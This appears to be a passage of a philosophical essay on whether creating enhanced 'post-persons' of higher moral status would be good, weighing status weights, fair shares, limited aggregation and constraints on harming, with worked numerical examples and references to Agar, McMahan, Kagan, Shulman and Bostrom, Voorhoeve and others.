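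Weighting gains avoids these results but doesn't rank outcomes consistently. Suppose a person with 60 units of welfare becomes a post-person. Her welfare doesn't change, so the enhancement counts as zero. We then raise her to 80, which counts as +40. We reverse the enhancement, again without changing her welfare, and then let her drop back to 60. Since she is now an ordinary person, this loss counts as −20. She is back where she started, yet the weighted changes add up to +20, and each repetition of the cycle would add another 20.

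So anyone who wants to use status weights to rank outcomes seems to need the levels, and has to accept that a rise in status can be an improvement even if nobody benefits. This implication is easier to accept for newly created post-persons, who had no earlier status to compare with. It makes the status-weight view less helpful for defending the kind of enhancement Agar mainly has in mind.

### Protection without extra weight

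Status might instead affect only what others may do to a being. McMahan argues that nobody is strictly inviolable, as the sacrifices most people accept in supreme emergencies suggest.

McMahan objects that absolute prohibitions give too much importance to tiny differences. If torture is absolutely wrong, there must be a definite boundary between torture and everything else. An act just short of torture would then be allowed if it prevented a catastrophe, but the mildest act of torture, though only very slightly worse, would be forbidden even if it prevented a much greater catastrophe. He concludes that most people really believe that everyone is violable, but to very different degrees.

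McMahan then supposes, for the sake of argument, that we may kill one innocent person only if doing so saves about 1,000 others from being wrongfully killed. If the others were post-persons, perhaps saving 950 or 900 of them would be enough. Conversely, it might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people to justify sacrificing one post-person. He calls these figures "not implausible" but does not derive them.

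The figure of 900 would correspond to a status weight of about 1.11, which is too small to reverse the verdict on B1, since 800 units would count as only 889. But the figure may not reflect status at all. McMahan also supposes that post-persons have a higher capacity for welfare and live significantly longer, so each of them would lose more by being killed. That alone may explain why we could save fewer. The figure of 2,000 is better evidence of special protection, though the victim in that case would also lose more than an ordinary person would.

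Frances Kamm treats inviolability as a matter of what it is permissible to do to people, not of what happens to them. A murder victim is no less inviolable for having been killed, because the murderer had no right to kill her. Kamm also discusses Kagan's suggestion that people might be more "saveable" if morality protected them less, in which case one kind of status would rise as the other fell. If surgeons could permissibly kill one patient to save five, for example, each of us would be less inviolable but more saveable, because others would be permitted to do more to save us.

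On a pure protection view, B1 is worse than A by 200 no matter how high post-persons' moral status is. Their status would matter only for what they could do to persons once post-persons existed. This looks like the most convenient view for Agar, because persons would lose protection but post-persons' gains would get no extra weight.

But he also thinks that a rescuer should save a post-person before a person, other things being equal. The rescuer doesn't sacrifice anyone, so protection against sacrifice can't explain this priority. If the two would lose equally by dying and we should still save the post-person, her survival must have greater weight.

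Fabiano (2024), in *Persons vs. supra-persons and the undermining of individual interests*, holds that a higher being is more inviolable because its interest in staying alive matters more than a lower being's equivalent interest. If that is right, a higher being can't have the extra protection without its interests also having some extra weight, at least when lives are at stake.

The weight might still apply only to certain goods. McMahan points out in *Suffering and Moral Status* that arguments about abortion and animals commonly assume that status affects how seriously objectionable killing is. One could accept this and still think that a toothache is equally bad for anyone. Suppose half of each post-person's 80 units came from goods to which status was relevant and half from simple comfort. The weight on the relevant half would then have to exceed 1.5, instead of 1.25, for B1 to be better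 than A.

### Fair shares

In *Of Mice and Men* (2005), Peter Vallentyne raised a problem for people who think that welfare should be equal. Mice have far less welfare than humans, so if we include them in the comparison, we should apparently transfer most of our resources to them, which Vallentyne thinks is crazy. He suggests that we stop comparing raw amounts of welfare, rather than exclude animals from the demand for equality. A mouse might be doing well for a being with its capacities, or its moral standing, and so have no complaint about having less than we do.

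Kagan similarly argues that if a higher status entitles a being to more welfare, we should divide each being's welfare by its status to find out who is worse off, in the sense of having less than a fair share. On his view, we also multiply a benefit by the recipient's status to find out how much it matters.

If post-persons had a status of 1.6, B1 would be perfectly fair, since 80 divided by 1.6 is 50. With a status of 2, their adjusted level would be only 40, and they would be worse off than persons. A fair division of the 5,800 units in B1 would then give each post-person about 97 and each person about 48, so persons would have to give up nearly 2 more units each.

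One of Agar's best arguments is that the worse off should have priority. Once we adjust for status, however, that priority may go to post-persons, and the argument would then count against his position.

The adjustment also explains how very well-off beings could still be "morally needy". With a status of 3, post-persons in B2 would have an adjusted level of 40 despite their 120 units, so persons with 50 might owe them something.

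None of this is a reason to create post-persons. In A, all 100 persons have equal shares, so nobody has a complaint about fairness. At a status of 1.6, B1 would be equally fair but would have 200 fewer units. A fair-share principle covers how to treat whoever exists, and showing that B1 was better would require something else, such as a status weight.

It is also doubtful whether the example of mice supports the same conclusion about persons. We may feel that a mouse with food, shelter and company has enough partly because it already has most of what a mouse can enjoy. Persons in B1 had 60 units before post-persons arrived, so they could certainly make use of more than 50. If we told them they now had more than their fair share, they could reasonably ask why their capacity to enjoy more didn't count.

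### The distribution of immunity

Beings can also have more or less protection from being sacrificed. In a longer article, published online in 2011 and in print in 2013, Douglas asked how creating post-persons would affect the way this protection is distributed. He argued that Buchanan had failed to show that post-persons were impossible or that they would do no harm. He allowed that they might make ordinary humans less immune to permissible harm, but pointed out that the overall distribution of immunity across beings need not be worse.

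This resembles his later argument about welfare and raises a similar question about what makes one distribution better than another. If the total amount of immunity matters, post-persons add a good deal, which might make up for what persons lose. If each being should have as much immunity as its status warrants, persons and post-persons would both have the right amount, and nothing would be wrong with the distribution.

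Equality is less favourable to Douglas. If we consider only persons, everyone has the same immunity, and the arrival of post-persons would end that equality. But once we include animals, immunity is already very unequal. If persons lost some of it, the gap between persons and animals would shrink while a new gap opened between persons and post-persons, so it isn't obvious which distribution is more equal.

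Douglas has also argued that a difference in status can't be bad in itself from an impartial point of view, because a being with a higher status must have some property that justifies it. That seems right about the difference itself, but people can still object to a justified difference because of how it affects their relations with others. Citizens who had always treated each other as equals might lose something valuable if a group arrived that could permissibly sacrifice them, even if the group's higher status were justified.

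We should also avoid counting lost immunity twice. In B1, persons may have dropped from 60 units to 50 partly because post-persons sacrificed some of them. If immunity matters only because it prevents such sacrifices, we have already counted its loss. We should count it separately only if having immunity is valuable even to people whom nobody ever tries to sacrifice.

Terrill calls the difference in protection the "inequality of immunity problem" and thinks it gives ordinary people a self-interested reason to worry, but gives those who base moral status on respect no rational reason to object. They might respond by strengthening the protection of beings of lower status before post-persons exist. At present this would presumably mean treating animals better, which would give persons some practice accepting limits on what a higher status allows.

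### Why enhanced beings might have a lower status

Gray thinks Agar and McMahan have the ranking reversed. On Gray's account, moral status depends on vulnerability. The more easily a being can suffer mental or physical harm, the more protection it should have and the higher its status. Radically enhanced beings would probably be less vulnerable than we are, so they would have a lower status.

Gray expects beings of higher moral status to be less vulnerable because they would control their own mental states. Doctors already treat some patients with deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes to change brain activity. One heroin user reported that his cravings rose and fell with the settings. Optogenetics, a method of making neurons respond to light, might eventually allow much finer control. People might then choose to feel calm or patient, and reduce their pain or fear, though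 Gray admits that this is speculative and a long way off.

The argument relies on two examples. In the first, a patient needs an organ, and two hospitals have willing donors. One hospital offers anaesthetics and painkillers, and the other refuses to. It would clearly be better to take the organ from the donor who won't feel the operation. Gray infers that we should also prefer post-persons as donors, since they could block their own pain.

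In the second example, a ship is sinking, and McMahan's view seems to give post-persons the first places in the lifeboats. Gray thinks persons should go first, because they would suffer from the cold and the fear of drowning, whereas post-persons could switch off both feelings. Gray adds that post-persons would already have had more experience in the same number of years, so persons would have a better claim to live longer.

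These are good reasons, but the equal-interests view can explain them without giving anyone a lower status. We should operate on the anaesthetised donor because the operation hurts her less. Nobody thinks the anaesthetic lowers her moral status. The ship example also leaves out most of what the passengers would lose by drowning. Gray grants that post-persons might have inner lives more valuable than ours. If so, each post-person might lose a better future than a person would, and we would have to weigh this against persons' greater fear and shorter experience of life.

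Many animals seem more vulnerable than humans, which makes the account harder to accept. Gray replies that animals' inner lives are probably less rich than ours, so they may not feel the deepest kinds of sadness and loss. Gray adds that if animals turned out to suffer more than we do, we should raise their status. This reply is consistent, but it implies that a richer mind makes a being more vulnerable, and post-persons might have very rich minds.

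Some humans are also less vulnerable than others. Gray mentions Jo Cameron, who at 71 had experienced little anxiety and described childbirth as a tickle, to show that people can live well without much pain. Presumably she doesn't have a lower status than her neighbours. Gray can say that status changes only when vulnerability changes in many ways at once. But this doesn't explain why a big difference in vulnerability should lower a being's status when a smaller one makes no difference. Buchanan asked a similar question about higher intelligence.

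If Gray's account did affect the weight of welfare, it would make B1 worse and might also reverse the verdict on B2. The 1,200 units in B2 outweigh persons' loss only if the weight is above 0.83. With a weight of 0.8, they would count as 960, less than persons' loss.

### Beings who gain more from the same resources

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom distinguish a being's moral status from its ability to benefit. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more welfare than a human from the same resources, and a "super-patient" if it has a higher moral status than a human. A being could be either without being the other. They write mainly about conscious artificial minds, but the distinction applies to any post-person.

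For example, a digital mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain might have a thousand years of experience in one year. If that experience was pleasant and took few resources to provide, the mind would be a super-beneficiary, even if each of its pleasures mattered no more than one of ours. On the equal-interests view, it might have a very strong claim to resources. A super-patient, by contrast, might gain little from what we gave it, though its gains would carry extra weight.

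A very efficient super-beneficiary resembles the utility monster, Robert Nozick's imaginary being that gains so much from everything that it seems to deserve all of it. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that we don't have to choose between giving such beings everything and giving them nothing. They compare three ways of dividing the world's resources:

| Share for super-beneficiaries | Share for humans | How the division fares |
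|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Best by ordinary human standards |
| 100% | 0% | Best for total welfare |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | About 99.99% as good as the best for total welfare, and perhaps over 90% as good as the best for humans |

The third division does well by both standards because more wealth adds little to the lives of people who are already very rich, whereas super-beneficiaries could go on turning it into welfare, for instance by creating more minds like themselves. Giving humans a tiny share would therefore barely reduce the super-beneficiaries' welfare. Shulman and Bostrom think that people who are unsure which standard is right, or who disagree about it, have good reason to prefer this division to a gamble between the extremes.

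The human share is adequate only on the assumption that digital minds would make the world enormously richer. The world economy now produces a little over $100 trillion a year. If 8 billion people shared 0.01% of that, they would get less than $2 each. To give everyone $10,000 a year from the same share, the economy would have to be several thousand times larger.

If growth on this scale happened, the loss in B1 would be unnecessary. A small transfer could bring persons back to 60 units, or well above that, and leave post-persons with nearly everything they had gained. This would be true even with a high status weight, as long as post-persons had so much that giving up a little hardly affected them.

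Dividing things this way might be harder if post-persons needed something other than wealth. A share of a rich economy is no use to a person who dies in a medical experiment, so persons would need a guarantee against being used this way as well as an income. Post-persons could probably give that guarantee without losing much if they had other ways to find their cures. If they didn't, protecting persons might require them to give up much more than 0.01% of what they had.

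## Limits on adding up gains against a person's loss

If post-persons could find cures only by experimenting on persons, adding up everyone's welfare might favour the experiments. Robert Nozick thought that results like this count against adding up welfare. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a utility monster that always gains more from a resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. If an apple gives an ordinary person one unit of pleasure and the monster 100, utilitarians should give the monster the apple, and the same reasoning applies to everyone's houses, time and organs. Nozick objected that utilitarianism therefore seems to require us to sacrifice ourselves to the monster.

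The utility monster gets everything because it gains so much, whatever its moral status. A post-person could also get everything while gaining much less, if its higher status gave its gains enough extra weight.

Derek Parfit doubted that we should trust our reactions to the utility monster. For one being to gain more than billions of people lose, its life would have to be millions of times as good as an ordinary life, and Parfit thought we can't really imagine that. Post-persons are easier to imagine, because each has only 120 units in outcome B2, twice what each person had in outcome A, and ten of them are enough to outweigh the loss to 100 persons.

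Nozick also asked about beings above us. He considered the view that we may sacrifice animals whenever this does enough good overall, but may not treat people this way. He wondered whether beings from another galaxy might stand to us as we stand to animals, and whether they could then justifiably use us for their own greater benefit. He distinguished three levels of protection:

1. Nobody may sacrifice the being for the sake of any other.
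2. Others may sacrifice the being for the sake of higher beings, but not for the sake of its equals.
3. Others may sacrifice the being for the sake of its equals as well as for higher beings.

If animals have level 3 and people have level 1, it is unclear what has level 2. Nozick suggested that people might have level 2 instead, and Agar's argument puts them there.

### The separateness of persons

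John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism fails to take the distinction between persons seriously. It makes sense for someone to put up with a painful operation to live longer, because the same person suffers and benefits. Utilitarians apply this reasoning to society, so that a large enough benefit to one person can justify another person's suffering. Suppose one person loses 50 units so that 26 post-persons can gain 2 each. The total rises by 2, but nobody gains 52 units, and the person who lost 50 gets nothing.

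Utilitarians can reply that they have already counted her loss at its full value, and that it would have outweighed the gains if there had been only 24 post-persons. If we let her loss override the gains anyway, we seem to be counting the other 26 individuals for less than they are worth.

Chappell (2018), in *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons*, gives a more careful version of this reply. He agrees that a benefit to one person can't cancel a loss to another, but he thinks the benefit can outweigh the loss. Suppose you have one painkiller and expect the same headache today and tomorrow. You should be indifferent about when to take it, because only your overall comfort is at stake. If two strangers had the headaches, you should feel torn, because each of them matters separately. Chappell thinks respecting the separateness of persons means having this second attitude. A utilitarian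 can have it, and can regret the loss to the person she doesn't help, without changing her mind about whom to help. In *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* (2025), he goes further, arguing that we fully respect separate people only if we think torturing five people to death is five times as bad as torturing one to death.

Seth Lazar, whom Chappell is answering, thinks the objection is about what we may do, not how we should feel. He describes a nature reserve manager who must cull some kangaroos to save the rest from starvation and disease. It would be callous to feel no regret, but Lazar thinks the cull is justified because kangaroos have a lower moral status than humans, so "we may justifiably ignore the separateness of kangaroos". Chappell replies that someone who regrets each death hasn't ignored the kangaroos' separateness.

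If Lazar is right, separateness protects persons from post-persons no more than it protects kangaroos from us, unless persons' status is high enough, and post-persons might think it isn't. If Chappell is right, separateness matters for kangaroos as well as for persons, but it doesn't stop us from adding up gains. On either view, someone who wants to protect persons needs a further principle about which gains we may add together.

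### When small gains don't count

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives an example that supports such a principle. Equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him very painful electric shocks. We would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes to rescue him now. Otherwise he must wait an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, no matter how many millions of people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything remotely as serious.

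But we should sometimes add claims together. If we could save either one person from death or a million people from paralysis, most of us would save the million. Scanlon suggested that a lesser harm may be serious enough to be "relevant" to a greater one, in which case the number of people affected matters. Paralysis is relevant to death, but missing part of a football match isn't relevant to Jones's shocks. Philosophers call this kind of view limited or partial aggregation.

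Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned the idea into a set of rules. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim, and claims compete if we can't satisfy them all. A claim is stronger the more the individual would gain from our help and the worse off she would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with. We should then satisfy the relevant claims with the greatest combined strength.

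Voorhoeve (2015) argues in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* that a claim is relevant only if the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. To test this, we imagine ourselves in each claimant's position, caring about ourselves as much as morality permits. For example, someone facing paralysis may use her own medicine to prevent it, even if the medicine could have saved a stranger's life, but she may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

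In an online survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve reports, 64% thought enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death but no number of mild headaches could. Only 4% thought enough of either could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey doesn't show what people in general believe. Better evidence may come from Oregon, where in 1990 officials used cost-effectiveness to set priorities for Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. They recommended ranking tooth capping above treatment for otherwise fatal appendicitis, and the public was outraged.

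### Relevance and status weights

Limited aggregation can protect persons when very many post-persons would each gain only a little. Suppose that one person would lose 50 units, each post-person would gain 2, and a claim is relevant only if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest competing claim. If we ignore how well off everyone is to begin with, a claim needs a strength of at least 10 to count against the person's 50. If we don't weight the post-persons' gains, they never count, even if there are a billion post-persons.

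If we multiply the gains by a status weight first, the result is different.

| Status weight | Strength of each post-person's claim | Relevant to the person's 50? | Post-persons needed to outweigh her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No | No number is enough |
| 4.9 | 9.8 | No | No number is enough |
| 5 | 10 | Yes | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | Yes | 3 |
| 30 | 60 | Yes | 1 |

At a weight of 5, the claims of five post-persons would together equal hers, and the claims of six would outweigh hers. At 4.9, no number of post-persons could outweigh her claim, so a tiny increase in the weight can change the result. Above a weight of 125, a post-person's claim would be more than 250, and her claim of 50 would be irrelevant because it would be less than a fifth as large. No number of persons losing 50 units each could then outweigh a single post-person who stood to gain 2 units.

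We could avoid this by measuring relevance before applying the weight. The post-persons' 2 units would then be irrelevant whatever their status, and the weight would matter only for claims that were already large enough to be relevant. For example, if each post-person would gain 10 units, six would outweigh the person's loss at a weight of 1, but two would be enough at a weight of 5.

Eggel and Martin, in *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts*, take a similar approach to humans and animals. They assume for the sake of argument that humans have a higher status, so the same harm counts for more when it happens to a human. But in their view, whether interests are relevant to each other depends on what kind of interests they are. Non-trivial interests, such as staying alive or keeping a limb, are relevant to each other, so a threat to enough animals can outweigh a threat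 to a few humans. They suggest this might happen with 1,000 animals for each human. Trivial interests are never relevant to non-trivial ones, so the enjoyment people get from hunting foxes can't justify killing the foxes, however many people enjoy it.

If the same rules applied to post-persons, they couldn't justifiably kill persons for entertainment or a slightly better meal, however high their status. But post-persons' interest in curing a fatal disease would be relevant to a person's interest in staying alive, and their higher status would count in their favour. Persons would therefore still be exposed to the medical experiments that Agar worries about most.

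Whether we should measure relevance before or after weighting depends on why small claims don't count. On Voorhoeve's account, we ask whether a post-person could permissibly keep 2 units for herself if giving them up would save a person from losing 50. Many people eat meat, so they would presumably say yes to the equivalent choice between a person and an animal. McMahan thinks they are wrong, because meat adds only trivially to the pleasure of a meal. Someone who agrees with him has a reason to measure relevance before weighting. Scanlon's example also seems to support measuring it first, because higher status wouldn't make missing fifteen minutes of football any worse for the viewers, or the shocks any less painful for Jones.

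However, measuring relevance first can be hard to accept when we are the higher beings. Suppose a mouse will suffer a loss of 10 units unless we let a million humans each have a headache, which is a loss of 1 unit. Each headache is less than a fifth as bad as the mouse's loss, so we would have to help the mouse. Even Singer, who gives the mouse's interests equal weight, could add up the headaches and help the humans.

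### Claims of very different sizes

Limited aggregation faces a version of the utility monster objection. In *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, Lohmar (2025) imagines a species whose members can have vastly more welfare than humans. Suppose we can either give one of them a benefit a million times larger than the greatest benefit a human could get, or use the same resources to give a billion humans the greatest benefit each could get. Helping the humans would do 1,000 times as much good, so utilitarianism favors helping them. But under limited aggregation, we ignore benefits that are tiny compared with the largest one at stake, so we have to help the single being.

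*Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster*, a forum post, describes a being that lives for an enormously long time and has slightly blurry eyesight for a few minutes each morning. Added up over its whole life, this inconvenience might exceed the harm of being tortured for days. If the being lived long enough, the total would be so large that the torture became irrelevant by comparison, and we would have to cure its eyesight rather than save any number of people from torture. Defenders of limited aggregation could refuse to add up trivial harms within one life, but they would then find it harder to explain their view by appealing to the separateness of persons, since these harms all fall on one individual.

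Lohmar proposes that a benefit is relevant if it is large enough either in absolute terms or relative to how much welfare the individual is capable of. Suppose a post-person would lose 500 units of welfare and each of many persons would lose 50. In absolute terms, each person's loss is a tenth of the post-person's, so it wouldn't count if the threshold were a fifth. But if each loss is half the welfare that the individual's life can contain, the losses are equally large in relative terms. The persons' losses would then be relevant, and 11 of them together would outweigh the post-person's loss.

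This seems fair to persons, whose lives are all they have, even if post-persons could have much more. It also doesn't help post-persons who would each gain only 2 units, since 2 units is an even smaller part of what they are capable of. Lohmar includes the absolute test because a relative test alone gives implausible results for smaller creatures. If a human headache were as large a harm as a bee's death, but much smaller relative to what a human life can contain, a relative test would require us to save the bee rather than spare all of humanity a headache.

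### Objections to limited aggregation

One common objection is that the view leads to cycles. Suppose we can prevent only one of these losses, and a claim is still relevant if it is at least a fifth as strong as its strongest competitor:

- One person loses 50 units.
- Five people lose 12 units each, or 60 in all.
- Thirty people lose 3 units each, or 90 in all.

If we compare only two options at a time, we should help the five rather than the one, and the thirty rather than the five. But 3 units is too little to count against 50, so we should help the one rather than the thirty. If all three options are available, we should help the five under Voorhoeve's rules. It seems odd that we should switch from the thirty to the five because we could also help the one, whom we won't help anyway.

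Voorhoeve replies that promises can have the same effect. Suppose you have a spare room but would rather live alone than take in an asylum seeker, and you have no duty to take one in. A friend then asks to stay, as you once promised he could. You may not break your promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to do the greater good of housing the asylum seeker. So the friend's request can make it wrong to live alone even though you don't end up hosting him. Similarly, respect for the person who would lose 50 might rule out helping the thirty without requiring us to help her. The example shows that an option we reject can affect what we should do. But Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve doesn't solve the problems that cyclic choices create.

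As Eggel and Martin explain, David Lefkowitz tries to deal with cycles by sorting harms into overlapping groups, or "orbits". If we label harms from A, the worst, to Z, the mildest, one orbit might run from A to M, another from D to S, and a third from K to Z. We may add up harms only when they share an orbit. Harms that are almost equally bad usually share one, and this is meant to answer the objection that any cut-off would be arbitrary. Eggel and Martin think it does, but M still counts against A while N doesn't, even though M and N hardly differ. The jump between weights of 4.9 and 5 is of the same sort.

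Risk raises a different problem for limited aggregation. Many people would drive to a pharmacy for a headache pill despite a tiny chance of a fatal accident, and each driver's choice seems reasonable. If a million people did this, each with a one-in-a-million chance of dying, we would expect about one death. But a defender of limited aggregation wouldn't let a known individual die to cure a million headaches, so she has to decide whether to judge these trips by each person's prospects beforehand or by what actually happens. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues from cases involving risk that no version of limited aggregation can be adequate. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that similar arguments work without any risk, and that limited aggregation really conflicts with certain principles about how choices made at different times should fit together.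 Wu rejects those principles, partly because they conflict with common intuitions about when people may favour themselves.

Horton has another argument, about groups whose members have claims of different strengths. Suppose a person who would lose 50 competes with 100 post-persons who would lose 4 each. Their claims are too small to be relevant to hers, so she wins. Then we add two claims of 13 to her side and one claim of 12 to theirs. If small claims count as soon as they are relevant to any claim on the other side, the claims of 4 now count, because 4 is more than a fifth of 13. The post-persons win by 412 to 76, even though we added more to the person's side. Horton thinks that views which avoid this result have another problem, which is that two groups can each win separately but lose when we combine them and compare them with the two losing groups combined. For example, patients who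 had priority at each of two hospitals could lose it when the hospitals merged.

In *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart accepts that the first result would be devastating but argues that some versions of limited aggregation avoid it. None can avoid the second result, but Hart doesn't think it is devastating. Philosophers have only begun to explore groups of this kind, according to the University of Manchester's *Partial Aggregation*. Such groups would matter a great deal in a society of persons and post-persons, since almost any policy would affect some members of each population a lot and others only slightly.

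None of these objections shows that we should let Jones go on being shocked if enough people are watching the match. The judgement about Jones is more convincing than any theory offered to explain it. But the objections make it risky to rely on an exact threshold when deciding whether to create post-persons.

The distribution of the losses also matters. In the earlier conversion example, ten persons gained 60 units each by becoming post-persons and 100 others lost 10 each, so the total fell by 400. But with a threshold of a fifth, a loss of 10 is irrelevant to a gain of 60, so limited aggregation would favour the change. If the same total loss fell on 20 persons, at 50 each, their claims would be relevant and would outweigh the gains by 1,000 to 600. Limited aggregation therefore supports Agar's case if post-persons would sacrifice a few persons, but may weaken it if they would make everyone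 slightly worse off.

### Constraints on harming

These examples are about whom to help. Many people also accept constraints on harming, which forbid some ways of treating people even when the results would be better. One such constraint forbids a surgeon to kill one patient to save five others. It also forbids the surgeon to kill one patient to stop five other surgeons from killing one each, so it isn't simply a goal of having as few killings as possible. Nozick thought of rights as limits on what each of us may do, rather than as things to promote.

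Reasons not to harm also seem stronger than reasons to provide benefits of the same size. McMahan compares causing a normal fetus to develop radical cognitive limitations with failing to enhance a fetus that already has them. Either way, someone grows up with limitations she needn't have had. But if doing harm is worse than allowing it, we have a stronger reason not to cause the limitations than to remove them. We could accept this without thinking one outcome is worse than the other.

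Seana Shiffrin argued in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999) that our purpose in causing a harm matters too. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save his life. But suppose a rich man drops gold cubes worth $5 million each from his plane as gifts to people on a nearby island, with whom he can't communicate. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. Shiffrin thinks the injured man has a complaint even if he is better off overall, because nobody may injure people without their consent just to give them a benefit they don't need.

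This is close to Agar's distinction between supreme emergencies and supreme opportunities. If we may not injure someone even for a large benefit to himself, it is hard to see why we could injure him to benefit somebody else. The people deciding whether to create post-persons would also be persons, so nobody would outrank anyone at that point. Even if Agar is right that rank explains why persons are protected, they would still be fully protected against the creators.

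But the creators' case differs from the surgeon's because he uses his patient's body to save the others, whereas they don't need to harm anyone to make a post-person. Any harm to persons would be a side effect of their decision, brought about by post-persons' later choices. Many philosophers think harm is easier to justify when it is a side effect, and we usually hold someone less responsible for harm that depends on another person's free choice. If a locksmith teaches an apprentice who becomes a burglar, we mainly blame the burglar.

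Agar can reply that there would be no burglar in his case. He assumes that post-persons would always act rightly, so if anyone has wronged the persons they sacrifice, it must be the creators. This is a good reply if the creators could foresee the sacrifices. But it gives us a reason against creating post-persons, not an absolute prohibition, because we often allow people to do things with foreseeable harmful side effects, such as building roads on which they know some people will die.

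Giving extra weight to reasons against harming could still change what the creators should do. In the example where ten persons gain 60 units each, suppose we count each loss of 10 twice when assessing the decision. Each loss then counts as 20, which is large enough to be relevant to a gain of 60, and the 100 losses outweigh the gains by 2,000 to 600. Large enough gains would again outweigh the losses.

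### Complaints against the creators

In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar argues that post-persons would find many supreme opportunities. He then takes up persons' complaints, before arguing that persons would be unlikely to receive adequate compensation. In his earlier article, he directed such complaints at the creators of post-persons, not at post-persons themselves.

This sort of complaint has an important advantage for Agar, because existing persons can complain if we create post-persons, whereas post-persons who never exist can't complain. Someone who thinks we should avoid the most serious complaint would therefore choose not to create post-persons.

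As it stands, the argument proves too much, because a couple's older children could make the same complaint about a new baby, and Jane's classmates could make it about her drugs. Someone's complaint that a decision makes them worse off is only a reason to look at the decision more closely. The argument also changes if the post-persons would be existing persons whom we had enhanced. If we stopped someone from rising from 60 units to 120, she could complain about missing out on 60 units, while each of the others could complain only about the 10 they would have lost if she had been enhanced.

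Agar's complaint is stronger than the older children's because persons would become liable to sacrifice. An example without post-persons can help us judge whether making someone liable in this way wrongs her. Suppose a nuclear power plant stands in an empty desert. If the reactor failed, nobody could justifiably force the workers to die to stop it, because there would be nobody else to protect. A developer then builds a town nearby. In Agar's view, sacrificing a few workers to save the town would now be permissible, so the developer has made the workers liable to harm without touching them.

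He doesn't seem to have wronged the workers just by building the town near the reactor. Whether he has depends on how likely the harm is, whether he had a good alternative, and what he did to protect them. If the reactor were extremely safe and people badly needed homes, the workers would have little to complain about. They would have a serious complaint if he knew the reactor was likely to fail and could have built the town elsewhere at little cost. They would have less of a complaint if they had agreed to the risk, or if he had paid for a better cooling system.

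It also depends on how much the people who live in the town benefit from it. If the same is true of post-persons, Agar can't use complaints to avoid Persson's question about how much post-persons would gain. He could reply that the future residents already exist and need somewhere to live, whereas post-persons need nothing until we create them. But if Pummer is right that the good lives of new beings can help to justify creating them, those lives might still answer the complaint.

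Complaints of this kind would also become rarer over time because of the non-identity problem. After a few generations, every living person might owe her existence to the decision, so she couldn't easily complain that it had made her worse off. She might still object that it had brought her into a society where others could permissibly sacrifice her, but she couldn't say it had taken away a protection she would otherwise have had.

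Even a decisive complaint would give Agar reason to say only that it would be wrong to create post-persons, not that the outcome would be bad overall. Someone could accept that B2 was better than A and still think the creators had no right to impose such a risk on everybody else.

We can separate the two claims by imagining that nobody creates post-persons. Perhaps they evolve by chance on a remote island, or arrive from another galaxy, as in Nozick's question. Persons lose just as much as they would if a laboratory had made the post-persons, and the post-persons have the same good lives. But there are no creators to complain about, and nobody has broken a constraint. If we still think the post-persons' arrival would be bad overall, we must be judging the gains and losses themselves.

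## What impartiality requires when status differs

Whoever judges the gains and losses ought to be impartial, and Persson thinks Agar isn't. Douglas similarly complains that Agar considers only the point of view of those who remain mere persons. We can agree that a judge should consider both sides and still disagree about how much weight to give each, especially when one side has a higher moral status.

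### Swapping places and treating like cases alike

Singer's attack on speciesism, the practice of favouring one's own species, draws on two earlier utilitarians. According to *Science and Speciesism*, he cited Jeremy Bentham's rule that each is to count for one and nobody for more than one, and Henry Sidgwick's claim that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's.

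We can test whether a ranking of outcomes is impartial by supposing that two individuals swap welfare levels and nothing else changes. The ranking should treat the new outcome as exactly as good as the old one. Economists call this requirement anonymity because the ranking depends on how many individuals are at each welfare level, not on who they are.

Impartiality requires us to treat like cases alike, so anyone who treats two individuals differently must be able to point to a relevant difference between them. For example, a teacher can fairly give a higher mark to a better essay, but not different marks to two equally good essays.

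Among persons with the same status, the two requirements usually lead to the same verdict, but they can conflict when status differs. Suppose there is one person and one post-person, and one has 50 units of welfare while the other has 80.

| How the judge counts welfare | Person 50, post-person 80 | Person 80, post-person 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 130 | 130 |
| Double for the post-person | 210 | 180 |
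| Double for the person | 180 | 210 |

Only equal weighting passes the swap test. But someone who gives post-persons a status weight of 2 can reply that she treats like cases alike, because post-persons have capacities that persons lack. If those capacities make their welfare matter more, a judge who ignored them would be like a teacher who gave every essay the same mark. So if status affects the weight of welfare, no ranking can both pass the swap test and take account of every relevant difference.

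A status weight doesn't favour particular individuals. If Ann, the person with 50 units, and Bea, the post-person with 80, traded everything, including their capacities, the score would still be 210. But a racist's ranking could pass this test too, if he accepted that his own interests would have mattered less had he belonged to another race. A defender of status weights therefore has to show that the capacities behind status are morally relevant in a way that race is not, and that they are relevant to how much welfare counts. Practical reason is clearly relevant to whether someone should be allowed to sign a contract, but it is much less clear why it should affect how much their toothache matters.

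Whether Agar is biased depends on why he gives persons' losses special weight. If he does so just because they are persons, he fails the swap test. He can't easily appeal to a relevant difference either, because on his own view the difference in status favours post-persons.

He would do better to say that persons are worse off. We can give priority to the worse off by counting the square root of each individual's welfare, so that extra units matter less the more someone already has. Welfare levels of 50 and 80 then score about 7.1 and 8.9, for a total of 16.0 whether the person or the post-person has the 80. This priority isn't a bias toward persons, because it would favor post-persons if they were worse off.

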